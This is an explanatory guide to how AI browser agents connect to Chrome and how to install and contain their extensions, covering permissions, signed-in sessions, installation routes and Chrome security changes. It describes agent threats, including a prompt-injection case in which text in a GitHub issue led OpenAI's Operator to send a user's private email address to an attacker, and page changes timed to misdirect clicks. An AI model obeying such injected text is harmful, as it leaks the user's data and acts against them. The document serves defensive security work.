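# Installing and containing browser extensions for AI agents that control a browser

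## How extensions work and how an agent controls a browser

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser to carry out a task, such as filing an expense claim or finding a figure on a government data portal. Examples are OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use. Some agents come with a browser or start a fresh one for each job. Others work inside the browser a person already uses and often depend on an extension. An extension is a small program, added to a browser, that can read or change pages and use browser functions that web pages cannot.

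Most people install extensions from a store run by the browser's maker, which checks each extension and update before publishing it (store review). Users sometimes load an agent's extension from a folder on their computer instead, by turning on a browser setting called developer mode. The browser's maker doesn't review the code of extensions loaded this way. The extension may then run in a browser signed in to the user's email and bank, directed by a language model that reads content strangers have posted on the web.

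### The parts of an extension

An extension is a folder of HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the same code that makes up a website. The only file that must have a fixed name is the manifest, `manifest.json`, which lists the extension's name, its parts and the permissions it requests. Google's *Get started* describes several parts, and an agent's extension relies mainly on two of them, the service worker and the content script. The service worker runs in the background and responds to browser events, such as a tab closing. It can call powerful browser functions but cannot read or change the contents of a page. A content script runs inside a web page. It can read and change everything there through the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's live tree of the page's elements, but it can call very few browser functions directly.

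The content script and the service worker therefore communicate by passing messages. In an example from Google's *Message passing*, a content script detects that a page offers a news feed and notifies the service worker, which updates the extension's toolbar icon. An agent's extension can use the same structure to do much more.

By default, Chrome runs a content script in an "isolated world", where the script shares the page's DOM but keeps its own variables and functions. Google's *Content scripts* gives the example of a page with a button. The page's script stores "hello" in a variable called `greeting`, and the extension's script stores "hola" in a variable of the same name. When the user clicks the button, both greetings appear in turn, because neither script has overwritten the other's variable.

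A developer can instead choose the "main world", which Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and several other browsers, defines as the environment that a script shares with the page's own JavaScript. Code there can reach the page's internal functions. Some products need this access. For example, a tool that stops employees from leaking data has to catch the data before the page sends it. But a main-world script loses the extension's special functions, according to *Content scripts*, a page in the documentation for the open-source development framework Extension.js. Any script that ran earlier in the page, including one from another extension, could also have tampered with the basic functions that the main-world script relies on, as a contributor warned in the developer forum thread *chrome.runtime.onMessage is undefined in MV3 content script* (2023).

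An extension cannot reliably identify messages from code it runs in a page's main world. Skenderovic (2026), in *Externally connectable and sanitize senders*, asked how an extension should check these messages. Oliver Dunk, who works with extension developers at Chrome, replied that Chrome cannot distinguish them from messages sent by the page's own scripts, so the extension must treat both as untrusted.

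Isolation is safer, but it doesn't fully protect the content script. A hostile page can still rearrange the elements the script depends on. The script also runs in the same operating-system process as the page, so a page that takes over that process can control the script too. Google therefore tells developers to assume that an attacker might have written any message from a content script, and to keep secrets out of content scripts. This is awkward for an agent because the part of the extension that reads the page is also the part the page can most easily interfere with.

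### Permissions

A permission covers either a set of websites or a browser function. The manifest specifies websites with address patterns, which can match one site or every site on the web. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, access to a site lets an extension fetch data from it and, with the right function permissions, inject scripts into its pages, read its cookies, and watch or alter its network traffic. A pattern that matches all sites gives the extension those powers on every site, including the user's bank. The much narrower `activeTab` permission grants temporary access to the current tab after the user invokes the extension.

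The function permissions that matter most for agents appear below, with the warnings that Google's *Permissions* gives for each.

| Permission | What it lets an extension do | Warning shown to the user |
|---|---|---|
| `tabs` | See the address and title of open tabs | Read your browsing history |
| `scripting` | Inject scripts into pages on sites it has access to | None of its own |
| `cookies` | Read and set cookies for sites it has access to | None of its own |
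| `webRequest` | Monitor network requests to sites it has access to | None of its own |
| `declarativeNetRequest` | Block requests by rule; with site access, also redirect them or change their headers | Block content on any page |
| `nativeMessaging` | Exchange messages with a program installed on the computer | Communicate with cooperating native applications |
| `debugger` | Inspect and control tabs | Access the page debugger backend; Read and change all your data on all websites |

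The warnings are a poor guide to what an extension can do. The `cookies` permission triggers none, although cookies keep a person signed in. The user instead sees a warning about site access and has to know what that access makes possible.

Native messaging lets an extension communicate with a program outside the browser. Chrome starts the program on the computer and passes messages between it and the extension, as Google's *Native messaging* describes. The program's configuration file must name each extension that may connect, and wildcards are not allowed. This list doesn't restrict the program itself, which can do anything the user's account on the computer allows.

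The debugger permission lets an extension send commands in the DevTools Protocol, which other programs can use to inspect and control a Chromium browser. Google's *Chrome DevTools Protocol* describes the commands and events as structured text messages, grouped into domains. For security reasons, Chrome gives extensions only 27 of the domains, but these include Input, DOM, Network and Storage. An extension with the debugger permission doesn't need separate permission to access sites, so it is hard to confine to a few websites.

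### Profiles and signed-in sessions

What an agent can do depends heavily on the profile it runs in. A profile is one set of cookies, logins, settings and extensions within a browser. It is stored in a folder, often named "Default", inside the user data directory. Chromium's *User Data Directory* explains how to start the browser with a different directory. With a new directory, the browser starts with no history or logins.

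A well-used browser profile can hold bookmarks, browsing history and saved logins. The test agents in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) had a tool that read all three directly from a Chrome profile on disk, decrypting the logins on demand.

An agent rarely needs the saved passwords, though, because the cookies are enough. When someone signs in to a website, the server creates a session ID and the browser stores it, usually in a cookie. From then on, the browser attaches that cookie to every request to the site, and the server treats whoever presents the ID as the user. A site can hide the cookie from scripts, but MDN's *Session management* notes that malicious code running in the user's browser can still make requests, and the browser will attach the cookie to them.

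An agent is in the same position. If it clicks "Send" in a signed-in mailbox, the message goes out under the user's name, and the mail server has no obvious way to detect that a program clicked the button. NIST, the US standards agency, rates session hijacking as damaging as an authentication failure in *B.6 Session Management*. Some sites ask for the password again before a risky step, such as changing the account's credentials, but reading mail or placing an order may not require it.

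### One cycle of an agent

A browser agent reads the page, chooses an action, sends the command, and repeats this loop until it finishes the task or gives up. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by whether they read structured text taken from the page, screenshots, or both.

At each step, the text-based agent in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) receives the user's instruction, its last action with any error message, the page's address, and a list of the visible elements it can act on. Each element has a short label such as "a51". The model then picks an action, such as clicking a51. A screenshot-based agent receives a screenshot and answers with coordinates.

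A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn "click a51" into a click in the browser. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) calls this layer the harness and shows how much an agent's performance depends on it. An early version of the WebFovea agent read screenshots at one scale and clicked at another, so every click landed at three quarters of the intended coordinates. A version that fixed this mismatch and some other problems completed 20 of 24 test tasks, up from 8, with the same model. The harness also matters for security, because anyone who can insert commands between the model and the page can act in the browser without having to fool the model.

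An agent's commands can reach the browser by several routes. In the most direct one, a control program starts a browser and sends it DevTools Protocol commands. WebFovea drives Chrome this way, and according to *GapLeak* (2026), Browser Use launches its own browser through Playwright, an automation library. A second design puts the agent in the extension. *GapLeak* gives the example of DoBrowser, a commercial agent that directly reads the active tab in the user's browser, where the user may already be signed in.

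The third route uses a relay extension, which passes an agent's commands to the browser and sends back what the page shows. The agent runs elsewhere, often as a program on the same computer, and reaches the extension through native messaging or a network connection. If the extension has the debugger permission, it can attach to a tab and forward each command as a DevTools Protocol message. Google's *chrome.debugger* calls this function an "alternate transport" for the protocol. To click, the extension sends the same Input command that a control program would send directly, and the command runs in a browser that holds the user's own sessions.

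The agent then reads the page again, but the page may change during the several seconds a model can take to choose an action. Jiang and colleagues show this on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads over the spot the agent was about to click and the click opens the advertiser's page. A malicious site could time such a change on purpose. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents and found the weakness widespread. Their remedy checks the page immediately before each action and cancels the action if something relevant has changed, which shortens the gap between checking and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

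### Four sources of harm

The first source of harm is a web page containing a prompt injection, which is text in a page, email or file that an agent takes as an instruction. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attack on OpenAI's agent Operator. A user asked the agent to investigate a public issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. Text in the issue directed the agent to copy the user's private email address from another site, Hacker News, and send it to the attacker.

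The attacker in that case only had to post text where the agent would read it, because the user was already signed in to Hacker News. The attack did not require access to the user's computer or a flaw in the browser.

The agent's extension can also be a threat, because its author may be dishonest or may lose control of the account used to publish updates. Google warns that an attacker who takes over that account could push malicious code to every user. The extension's permissions limit the damage. If the manifest covers two websites, a malicious update can access only those two until someone approves more. An agent meant to work anywhere on the web needs far broader access, so a malicious update could do much more harm.

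A co-installed extension is any other extension in the profile the agent uses, such as a coupon finder somebody added years ago. If it has access to all sites, it can read the pages the agent reads and change them before the agent sees them. In some designs, it may also be able to send commands to the agent's extension. Security work on extensions tends to assume this problem doesn't arise. *CELLMATE*, itself a browser extension that restricts what agents can do, assumes that no malicious extension is interfering with web requests, and Meng and colleagues remark in a footnote that a user who has one faces bigger problems than prompt injection. Skenderovic takes much the same view of the data-protection extension discussed in the forum thread. Developers can reasonably leave this problem out of scope, but the person who sets up the agent still has to decide which extensions share its profile.

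The last source is malware already on the computer, which the browser is least able to defend against. Malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies, and Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) concede in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system. With Google's Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), Chrome creates a key in the computer's security chip and must prove that it holds the key each time a site renews a short-lived cookie, so a cookie copied to another machine soon expires. Websites have to add support for the scheme. In May 2026, Google made DBSC generally available to Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows, switched on by default (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026).

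Binding a session to a device does little against the other three sources. A misled agent or a rogue extension acts through the user's own browser, which runs on the bound device and can use its key. Malware can do the same if it stays on the device instead of copying the cookies elsewhere.

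## Deciding whether the agent needs an extension

An extension gives another piece of code access to the agent's browser, and many agents can do without one. The choice depends mostly on which logins the task needs and whether anyone will be at the computer while the agent works. Some setups also add extensions for secondary purposes, such as blocking ads or hiding personal data from the agent.

### Four ways to give an agent a browser

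The simplest option is for a program to start a new browser instance with its own user data directory and control it through the DevTools Protocol. Google's Chrome DevTools MCP server, which gives coding agents browser tools, does this by default. It reuses the directory between sessions unless the user chooses a setting that deletes it when the browser closes. Playwright offers the same choice and keeps a separate profile for each project.

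The user can add logins to a fresh browser. ArchiveBox, an open-source program that saves copies of web pages, needs this for pages behind a login. In ArchiveBox's *Chrome / Chromium Setup*, the user opens the program's own browser, signs in once and closes it, and later captures use the same session. It is better for a person to sign in, because agents often fail when they try, according to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*.

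Some agent makers now build a separate browser into their apps. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* advises users of the coding agent Codex to try the app's browser first for public pages and local previews, and to keep the extension for sites that need a login. Claude Desktop also has a built-in browser. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the company's Cowork agent uses that browser by default unless the person already uses Claude's Chrome extension.

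An agent can also attach to the browser the user already has open. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes the consent step that Chrome 144 added for this. Remote debugging stays off until the user enables it on one of Chrome's internal pages. Chrome then asks for permission every time the MCP server requests a session, and shows a banner at the top of the window throughout the session. Once the user clicks "Allow", the agent can reach all the data in the profile, including open tabs and cookies, and works alongside any extensions the user has installed.

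Google's documentation is inconsistent about what the server sends to Google. In its guide to attaching, Google says the server sends the company no browser data or telemetry. But its list of settings shows that usage statistics are on by default, as is a feature that sends the addresses of pages in performance traces to a Google service. The user can turn both off.

A relay extension with the debugger permission works in the user's everyday profile as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Playwright publish one in the Chrome Web Store, although Anthropic's also has a side panel where the user can give Claude tasks directly. To install the extension, the user has to accept broad permissions. Chrome's prompt for the Codex extension may list the page debugger, all data on all websites, bookmarks, downloads, and the browsing history from every device where the user is signed in. Anthropic's extension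 needs 15 permissions. After installation, Chrome shows a banner when the extension starts debugging but doesn't ask for consent again. Codex does ask before it uses each new website, but that check is part of OpenAI's software and the user can switch it off.

The remaining option is an agent built into the browser. Google's agent Gemini Spark began working in desktop Chrome in July 2026, starting in the US (Android Authority, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, 2026). According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Spark can reach every site the user can, including sites where the user is signed in. With permission, it can also use logins saved in Google's password manager. Gemini may prompt the user to take over for payments or account creation, and it aims to prompt for confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form. Google cautions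 that these safeguards don't guarantee protection against every risk.

| Way of connecting | Logins the agent reaches | What the user must click | Third-party code it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh browser | None at first, then any that the user adds there | Nothing, apart from signing in where needed | A control program; no extension, unless the tool bundles some |
| Attachment to the running browser | All logins in the open profile | Enable remote debugging, then "Allow" at each connection | A control program; no new extension |
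| Relay extension | All logins in the profile that holds the extension, within any limits the extension sets | Add the extension and accept its permissions; some products also ask about each site | An extension with the debugger permission, and usually a program that sends it commands |
| Agent built into the browser | All logins in that browser, plus saved passwords with permission | Confirm or take over sensitive steps | None beyond the browser maker's own |

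Attachment and a relay extension give the agent access to much the same logins. Attachment leaves nothing new in the browser when the session ends, but an extension stays until the user removes it, and its publisher can change its code in the meantime.

### What changed in Chrome 136

Before Chrome 136 (2025), a control program could use either of two command-line switches to start the user's ordinary Chrome with its everyday profile and take control without a prompt. `--remote-debugging-port` opens a network port that several programs can use, and `--remote-debugging-pipe` opens a private channel to the program that started Chrome.

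Both switches rested on the assumption that whoever started Chrome had a right to everything in it. This was convenient for developers, but also for infostealers, malware that collects cookies and passwords. In 2024, Google added App-Bound Encryption, which makes it harder for other programs to read the cookies and credentials that Chrome stores. Harris (2025) writes in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* that account hijacking through such theft fell substantially, but that attackers then turned to remote debugging. A browser has to decrypt its own cookies to use them, so a program that controls the browser doesn't have to break the encryption. Security researchers had discussed this technique since 2018, and Harris says Google's internal data showed it becoming more popular, though he gives no figures.

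From version 136, Chrome ignores both switches if they apply to the default user data directory. A control program has to name a different directory as well, and Chrome encrypts the data there with a different key. A program could still copy the everyday directory to a new location and open it there, but because the key is different, the new browser should be unable to read the copied cookies.

The change made little difference to most developers, because the usual instructions for debugging Chrome from a code editor already called for a separate directory. For automation, Harris recommends Chrome for Testing, where the switches work as before. But Chrome for Testing is a separate browser, so it doesn't give an agent the logins in the user's ordinary Chrome.

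An attacker already running code on the machine can still turn on debugging, as Gomez (2026) showed in *Return of the Cookie Monster*.

### Existing logins and absent users

An agent that relied on the switches could no longer control the user's everyday profile. The attachment feature in Chrome 144 restored that control, but only when a person is there to click "Allow". The restriction on the switches didn't apply to the debugger permission, so an extension could still send DevTools Protocol commands from inside the everyday profile. The user approves that permission once, at installation.

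This matters most to people who start a job and walk away. If someone messages an agent on their home computer from a phone, Chrome's dialog would appear on a screen nobody is watching. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, offers its extension for this situation. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* recommends an isolated browser by default. When the user needs existing logins, it recommends attachment if they are at the computer and the extension if they are away. Anthropic's extension can also run tasks on a daily, weekly or monthly schedule.

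Google added the dialog to stop malicious programs from connecting to a user's browser without the user's knowledge. With a relay extension, that protection depends on how well the extension checks who is sending it commands.

An agent can also run unattended in a fresh browser that keeps its directory, using accounts that the user signed in to beforehand, so the user's absence alone doesn't justify an extension. Sessions expire, however, and then somebody has to sign in again. This approach may also fail with a company's internal tools, which are often behind single sign-on or a private network. Playwright's *Attach & Detach* gives three reasons to use its extension: complex logins of this sort, pages that depend on an installed extension, and tabs that the user already has open. A relay extension is hard to avoid only when the agent needs something that exists solely in the everyday browser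 and nobody will be there to approve a connection.

Even then, a reviewed extension from the store is usually enough. Relay extensions have tended to start as unpacked extensions and move to the store later. Playwright's earlier instructions had users download the extension from GitHub and load it in developer mode, and OpenClaw now treats its unpacked copy as a fallback for development. Unreviewed code is necessary when the relay's author hasn't published it yet or the user has modified it.

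### Helper extensions

Extensions can also be useful to a program that doesn't need a relay. ArchiveBox controls Chrome directly through the DevTools Protocol, but it uses extensions to clean up and save the pages it visits. Its maintainer, Nick Sweeting, described this setup in January 2026, in a discussion that Dunk (2025) started in *RFC*.

Dunk asked developers how they used `--load-extension`, a switch that let a program start Chrome with an unpacked extension. Malicious software was abusing the switch, and Google removed it from ordinary Chrome in version 137. Sweeting wrote that the removal had severely affected ArchiveBox, which relies on three extensions: SingleFile, which saves a page as a single HTML file; ArchiveWeb.page, which also archives pages; and I Still Don't Care About Cookies, which dismisses consent notices. Users can add others, such as the ad blocker uBlock Origin,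 to alter pages before saving them.

ArchiveBox runs these extensions in ordinary Chrome, partly because many users already have it and partly because Sweeting wants websites to see the same browser fingerprint and cookie behaviour. Several processes control the browser at once through a debugging port. Chrome has a newer command for loading unpacked extensions, but it works only through the debugging pipe, which doesn't support several processes at once. Sweeting asked for an exception to the removal of the old switch, limited to separate user data directories and requiring an explicit opt-in. Dunk thought this unlikely because such guardrails would be less effective than removing the switch. He suggested running a program that relays commands from the processes through the pipe.

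Sweeting needed to load extensions automatically, but a person setting up one agent may not. If the agent's browser keeps its user data directory, the user can install a helper extension from the store by hand once, and it will stay installed. An unpacked copy becomes attractive when a tool creates a new browser for every job and nobody is there to install the extension manually.

Some extensions are unnecessary. ArchiveBox's *Chrome Plugin Architecture* lists the ad blocker and the cookie-notice extension as off by default. SingleFile can run as a command-line tool. ArchiveBox uses its own scripts to close pop-ups and scroll through long pages, and the DevTools Protocol to take screenshots and produce PDFs.

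Other tools add extensions by default. Browser Use loads uBlock Origin, a cookie-notice handler and ClearURLs, which removes tracking codes from links, unless the user changes a setting described in its *All Parameters*. Anyone assessing a Browser Use setup should check for extensions even if the user didn't install any.

An extension missing from the store can't always be installed from an unpacked copy. Chrome no longer supports the full uBlock Origin, because it is built on Manifest V2, an older version of the extension format. Chrome can still run uBlock Origin Lite, which BrowserOS's *Ad Blocking* calls significantly weaker. BrowserOS makes a competing browser that still runs the full version, so it has a reason to emphasize the difference. For an agent that only needs fewer banners in its screenshots, the Lite version is probably enough.

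Occasionally, a helper is available only as unreviewed code. Hoardy-Web, another archiving extension, isn't in the Chrome Web Store because it appears to violate the store's terms of use. The simplest way to install it in a Chromium browser is to load it in developer mode, but it then gets no automatic updates, so users have to check for new releases and install them by hand.

### Extensions that protect the agent

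Some extensions exist to limit what an agent sees or sends. One is CELLMATE, a research system from Meng and colleagues. Another, agent-browser-shield from the software company PixieBrix, covers personal data and secrets with labels such as "[PII masked]" (PII means personally identifiable information).

Installing agent-browser-shield can mean giving up the protection of an isolated browser. OpenClaw's isolated browser blocks unpacked extensions to preserve its isolation, so it can't load agent-browser-shield, which comes as a folder or ZIP file. PixieBrix's *Use with OpenClaw* suggests either installing the extension in the user's own browser and attaching OpenClaw to that browser, or uploading the extension to Browserbase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud. Attaching OpenClaw to an everyday profile gives the agent access to the user's real accounts, while the extension hides only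 some of what the agent reads there. PixieBrix recommends a separate profile for anything sensitive, which avoids most of the problem.

The filter is more useful on a site the agent must sign in to, such as a customer database full of phone numbers. When an agent reads public pages in a fresh browser, the filter has little personal data to hide, so the extension may add more risk than it removes.

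If the publisher has a protective extension in the store, the store version is enough. Unreviewed code is the only choice for a research prototype, a new product that isn't in the store, or a filter that a company wrote for its own data. Simple restrictions may not require an extension. The Chrome DevTools MCP server, for example, can block chosen web addresses and remove sensitive network headers before they reach the agent.

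### Coding agents that build extensions

A coding agent that writes an extension has to load it into a browser to see whether it works. The code is new, so no store has reviewed it. The agent loads the folder, tries the extension on a page, fixes the errors and loads it again.

Google's server has tools for loading extensions, but they are off by default and work only when the server connects to Chrome through the pipe. The server also restricts which folders its tools can read. If neither the user nor the agent's software has named a project folder, the tools can read only the computer's temporary directory. An agent with the extension tools can also load an extension that somebody else wrote, so it makes sense to leave them off for work that doesn't need them.

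Chrome for Testing suits this job because it still lets a program load an unpacked extension at startup. Some developers in Dunk's discussion objected that their customers use ordinary Chrome, so tests should too. One found that Chrome for Testing blocked third-party cookies by default, and later found a switch that turns off experimental settings like this. Dunk replied that the test builds match Chrome's releases and should give more consistent results because Google's server-side experiments don't affect them. The agent can test the extension repeatedly in Chrome for Testing, and a person can then check the finished version in ordinary Chrome, which still has the "Load unpacked" button.

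### A decision procedure

1. Start with a fresh browser and a temporary user data directory. This is enough for public pages and for testing a website on the same computer. Turn off any bundled helper extensions that the task doesn't need.
2. If the task needs a login, sign in by hand in the agent's browser and keep its directory. Add only the accounts that the task requires. This works for unattended jobs too, until a session expires.
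3. If the task depends on something that exists only in the everyday browser, and a person will be present, attach to that browser and turn remote debugging off afterwards. An agent built into the browser is an alternative if its confirmation steps suit the task.
4. If the task depends on the everyday browser and nobody will be present, use a relay extension from the store.
5. For blocking ads, saving pages or filtering data, look for a setting or script in the agent's own software, then for a store extension. Load an unpacked extension only if neither will do the job or if the agent is building the extension itself, and use a profile that holds no logins beyond those the task needs.

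## Choosing how to install the extension

A Chromium browser can install an extension from the store, through an organisation's policy, from a folder the user picks, through a command-line switch, or on instructions from a control program. The route determines who reviews the code before installation and who can change it later. The store is usually enough for an agent. The other routes exist mainly for companies, developers and automated tests, and malware has abused several of them.

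### From the store

To install from the Chrome Web Store, the user opens the extension's listing, clicks a button and accepts the permission warnings. The store signs the package, which helps reveal tampering. Chrome checks for updates every few hours and installs them automatically, as Google's *Self-host for Linux* describes. Chrome can also turn off an installed extension that Google finds unsafe, according to Google's *Manage extensions disabled by Chrome*. The code of Chromium (2017) included a feature, on by default, for disabling malicious extensions remotely.

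Automatic updates deliver security fixes quickly, but they also make a stolen developer account dangerous. Google's *What's happening in Chrome Extensions, June 2025* (2025) announced that developers can generate a private key and choose to have the store reject any upload not signed with it. A thief who has only the account password then can't publish an update.

Another program can start the installation of an extension from the store. This suits a relay extension, which often needs a companion program on the same computer. The companion's installer writes an installation request to the Windows registry or, on macOS, to a small file, and Chrome reads it the next time it starts. Google's *Use alternative installation methods* explains that on both systems the request may point only to the store, and the user must enable the extension in a dialog. If the user later removes the extension,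 Chrome ignores the request from then on.

Chrome is more permissive on Linux, where a request can point to a package on the computer or on any server, and Chrome installs it without a prompt. The developer signs the package with a private key and must sign every update with the same key. The signature shows that an update comes from whoever holds the key, but nobody at Google has reviewed the code.

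A store extension and its companion program update separately. Chromium's *Chrome Extension Developer FAQ for upcoming changes in May 2015* warned developers about this because they don't control when Chrome updates the extension. A relay can therefore stop working for a while if either the extension or the program updates before the other.

### Through an organisation's policy

An administrator can install an extension on every computer the organisation manages. Google's *Set Chrome app and extension policies (Windows)* describes two settings that do this without asking the user. The user can disable an extension installed with `normal_installed`, but can't disable or remove one installed with `force_installed`.

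The extension can come from the store or from the organisation's own server. On Windows, Chrome allows forced installation from outside the store only on computers that have joined a Microsoft Active Directory or Azure Active Directory domain, or that are enrolled in Chrome Enterprise Core, Google's browser management service. Srinivasan (2025) quotes this rule from Chrome's policy documentation in *ExtensionInstallForceList Not Working*. Google's help page for Windows mentions only Active Directory.

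An organisation that hosts its own copy of an agent's extension can review one version and distribute exactly that version. By default, however, Chrome uses the address in the policy only for the first installation and takes later updates from the address in the extension's manifest, according to Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy*. The next version could therefore come straight from the author's server without the organisation's review. To prevent this, the administrator has to set `override_update_url`.

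Malware on a personal computer can force an extension to install by writing policy settings that Chrome treats as an administrator's approval. The user can't remove the extension, and Chrome may display a notice that an organisation manages the browser when none does. Clubic's *Google Chrome veut empêcher les extensions de détourner votre page Nouvel onglet* reported in August 2026 that Google was preparing to block forced extensions that replace the new tab page or change the default search engine. The block had not yet reached the stable version of Chrome. It would not cover an extension that quietly reads pages, although TechRepublic's *Chrome to Block Policy-Abusing Extensions on Personal Devices* points out that attackers could use the same mechanism to keep extensions that collect browsing data in place.

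### From a folder, by hand

To load an unpacked extension, the user opens Chrome's extensions page, turns on developer mode, clicks "Load unpacked" and picks the folder that contains the manifest. Chrome doesn't require a signature, and it shows no permission warnings even if the manifest lists the debugger permission and access to every website. Chrome runs the code directly from the folder, so any program that can write to it can change the extension. To update the extension, the user replaces the files and reloads it.

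Turning developer mode off now disables unpacked extensions. In *PSA*, Dunk (2024) announced this change for Chrome 133, and Google later moved it to Chrome 134. A comment in Chromium's code describes the same behaviour. Someone who loads an agent's extension unpacked has to keep developer mode on while using the agent, but can quickly stop every unpacked extension in the profile by turning it off.

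Users can easily forget that developer mode is on. A developer who posts as woxxom asked for an always-visible indicator, perhaps a different icon for the extensions menu, because the existing switch is on a page that few people visit. Google's staff answered other questions in the thread but didn't respond to this request.

Before Chrome 138, developer mode also let extensions with the right permission run user scripts, which are pieces of code that a user supplies to change web pages. From version 138, each extension has its own switch for this, as Google's *Enabling chrome.userScripts in Chrome Extensions is changing* explains. The first time the new version started, it turned the switch on for extensions that already had the permission in profiles with developer mode on, so it is worth checking those switches when reusing an old profile for an agent.

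### From the command line or a control program

The program that starts the browser can pass the `--load-extension` switch with the path of the extension's folder, and the browser then opens with the extension already running. The switch still works in Chromium and Chrome for Testing but no longer works in ordinary Chrome.

A control program can also load a folder into a browser that is already open. The DevTools Protocol command for this, `Extensions.loadUnpacked`, takes the folder's path and returns the extension's ID. WebDriver BiDi, a newer standard for controlling browsers from different makers, has an equivalent command, `webExtension.install`. Both commands work in ordinary Chrome if the program starts the browser with certain switches.

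| Route | Who checks the code first | Signature | What the user sees | How it updates | Can Google disable it remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome Web Store | Google, through store review | The store's | Permission warnings | Automatically | Yes |
| Organisation's policy | Google if the store hosts it; otherwise only the organisation | The store's or the developer's | No prompt | Automatically, from the manifest's address unless the policy overrides it | Google can withdraw a store listing; a self-hosted copy has none |
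| "Load unpacked" | Nobody, unless the user does | None | The developer mode switch and a folder picker, but no permission warnings | By hand | No dependable way; the user can turn developer mode off |
| Command line (Chromium or Chrome for Testing) | Nobody, unless the user or tool maker does | None | No prompt | The browser loads whatever the folder holds at launch | No dependable way |
| DevTools Protocol or WebDriver BiDi | Nobody, unless the user or tool maker does | None | No prompt | The control program loads the folder again | No dependable way |

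Google has little control over a particular unpacked extension. The extension has no store listing for Google to withdraw, and moving its folder normally gives it a new ID, so a block on the old ID would no longer apply. Administrators can set a policy for extensions that publishers have withdrawn from the store, but according to Google's *Set app and extension policies*, that policy doesn't cover copies loaded in developer mode or from the command line.

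### Why Google removed `--load-extension`

Google has struggled for more than a decade to let developers install extensions from outside its store without letting malware do the same. When it first restricted Chrome on Windows to extensions from the store, it exempted the developer channel, an early-release version of the browser. Malware then moved people onto that channel without their consent and installed extensions there. Google closed the exemption in May 2015 and extended the rule to every Mac channel that July, according to the Chromium Blog (2015).

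Some developers wanted a setting that would allow extensions from outside the Chrome Web Store. Google refused because, according to Chromium's FAQ, Windows and macOS didn't confine programs the way phones do, so Chrome couldn't tell whether the user or a malicious program had changed the setting.

The same problem arose with `--load-extension`. Any program that could start Chrome could use the switch to add an extension without the user's approval. When Dunk asked developers about the switch in March 2025, he had already ruled out limiting it to developer mode, because software could get around that too easily. Peter Bloomfield, a developer with business customers, suggested allowing the switch where an enterprise policy explicitly enabled developer tools. Dunk discussed the idea with his colleagues but replied that attackers sometimes set policies too, and the fake policies reported in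 2026 support his answer.

Another developer proposed keeping the switch and showing a banner whenever a program used it, similar to Chrome's existing notice about automated test software. People would have seen this warning only after the extension had started running.

Several developers said they already tested in Chromium or could move to Chrome for Testing. The strongest objections came from people who needed to know how an extension behaves in the browser their users have. Alexei Miagkov, who works on the tracker-blocking extension Privacy Badger, said his project used the switch for tests and for the web crawls that train the extension. He called it unacceptable to confine this work to a special test build. Bloomfield's extension inspects web requests, so every page loads slowly if the extension runs slowly, and he feared that testing in another build would hide such problems. Jennifer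 Shehane of the test-tool maker Cypress said many of its users weren't comfortable testing in a different browser from the one their customers use.

Chen (2025) announced the removal in *PSA* on April 4, on behalf of Chrome's Counter Abuse team, and wrote that the feedback suggested the change was safe for most developers. It took effect in Chrome 137 on Windows, macOS and Linux, according to Google's *Chrome 137 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025). The notes came out on May 20, so toolmakers had less than seven weeks to prepare. Dunk apologised after Shehane said Cypress had followed the original discussion but missed the announcement in a separate thread, and found out only when someone filed an issue with Cypress.

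Some teams had no replacement ready. Athul Devkar of the identity company Okta reported in May that the change had broken his team's tests in Selenium, an automation tool. He said Chromium, Chrome for Testing and manual loading were all unsuitable. By then, Google had helped add extension loading for all Chrome channels to Puppeteer, another automation tool. Dunk could offer only sample code for Selenium, because its maintainers had not yet committed to a built-in method.

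Google removed two related switches in Chrome 139. `--disable-extensions-except` turned off every extension except those on a list, and `--extensions-on-chrome-urls` let extensions run on Chrome's own internal pages. In a second notice titled *PSA* (2025), Chen wrote that malicious software commonly used the two switches to load unwanted code and hide it. Both switches still work in Chromium and Chrome for Testing. Chrome 139 also added a narrower switch for developers debugging extension pages.

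The second removal also caused a problem for Fyodor Kurlyuk, whose extension monitors video calls and depended on an internal Chrome page that shows connection details. He asked for an exception for that page and worried about sending security-conscious users to another browser. Bloomfield asked whether Google would also remove `--disable-extensions`, which turns off all extensions. His company had written software to help customers block that switch because it can override their enterprise policies. Neither received an answer in the thread.

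### The "unsafe" flag and the private pipe

Google kept programmatic loading in ordinary Chrome, but the control program must start Chrome with `--enable-unsafe-extension-debugging` and connect through the debugging pipe. Chromium's definition of the DevTools Protocol states both conditions, and Selenium's *Class LoadUnpackedCommandSettings* shows that they still appeared in protocol version 148.

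Dunk listed the conditions without explaining them, but the reasons are fairly clear from how the connections work. If extensions could be loaded over a debugging port, malware could wait for a developer or an agent to open a port and then add its own extension, whereas another program can't simply join a private pipe.

The flag separates permission to control pages from permission to install extensions, and most automation needs only the first. If an agent has a tool that sends DevTools Protocol commands directly, leaving the flag off keeps a prompt injection from getting the agent to install an extension with that tool that would outlast the task. The word "unsafe" in the flag's name also warns a person who types the command, but it does little for someone whose tool adds the flag automatically. Tessl's *cdp ext pilot*, a skill that teaches agents to test extensions, adds it automatically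 for Chrome 137 and later.

Since version 136, Chrome has also ignored the pipe switch for the default user data directory. A control program that meets the conditions can still load an unreviewed extension into ordinary Chrome, but only with a separate directory, away from the user's everyday logins.

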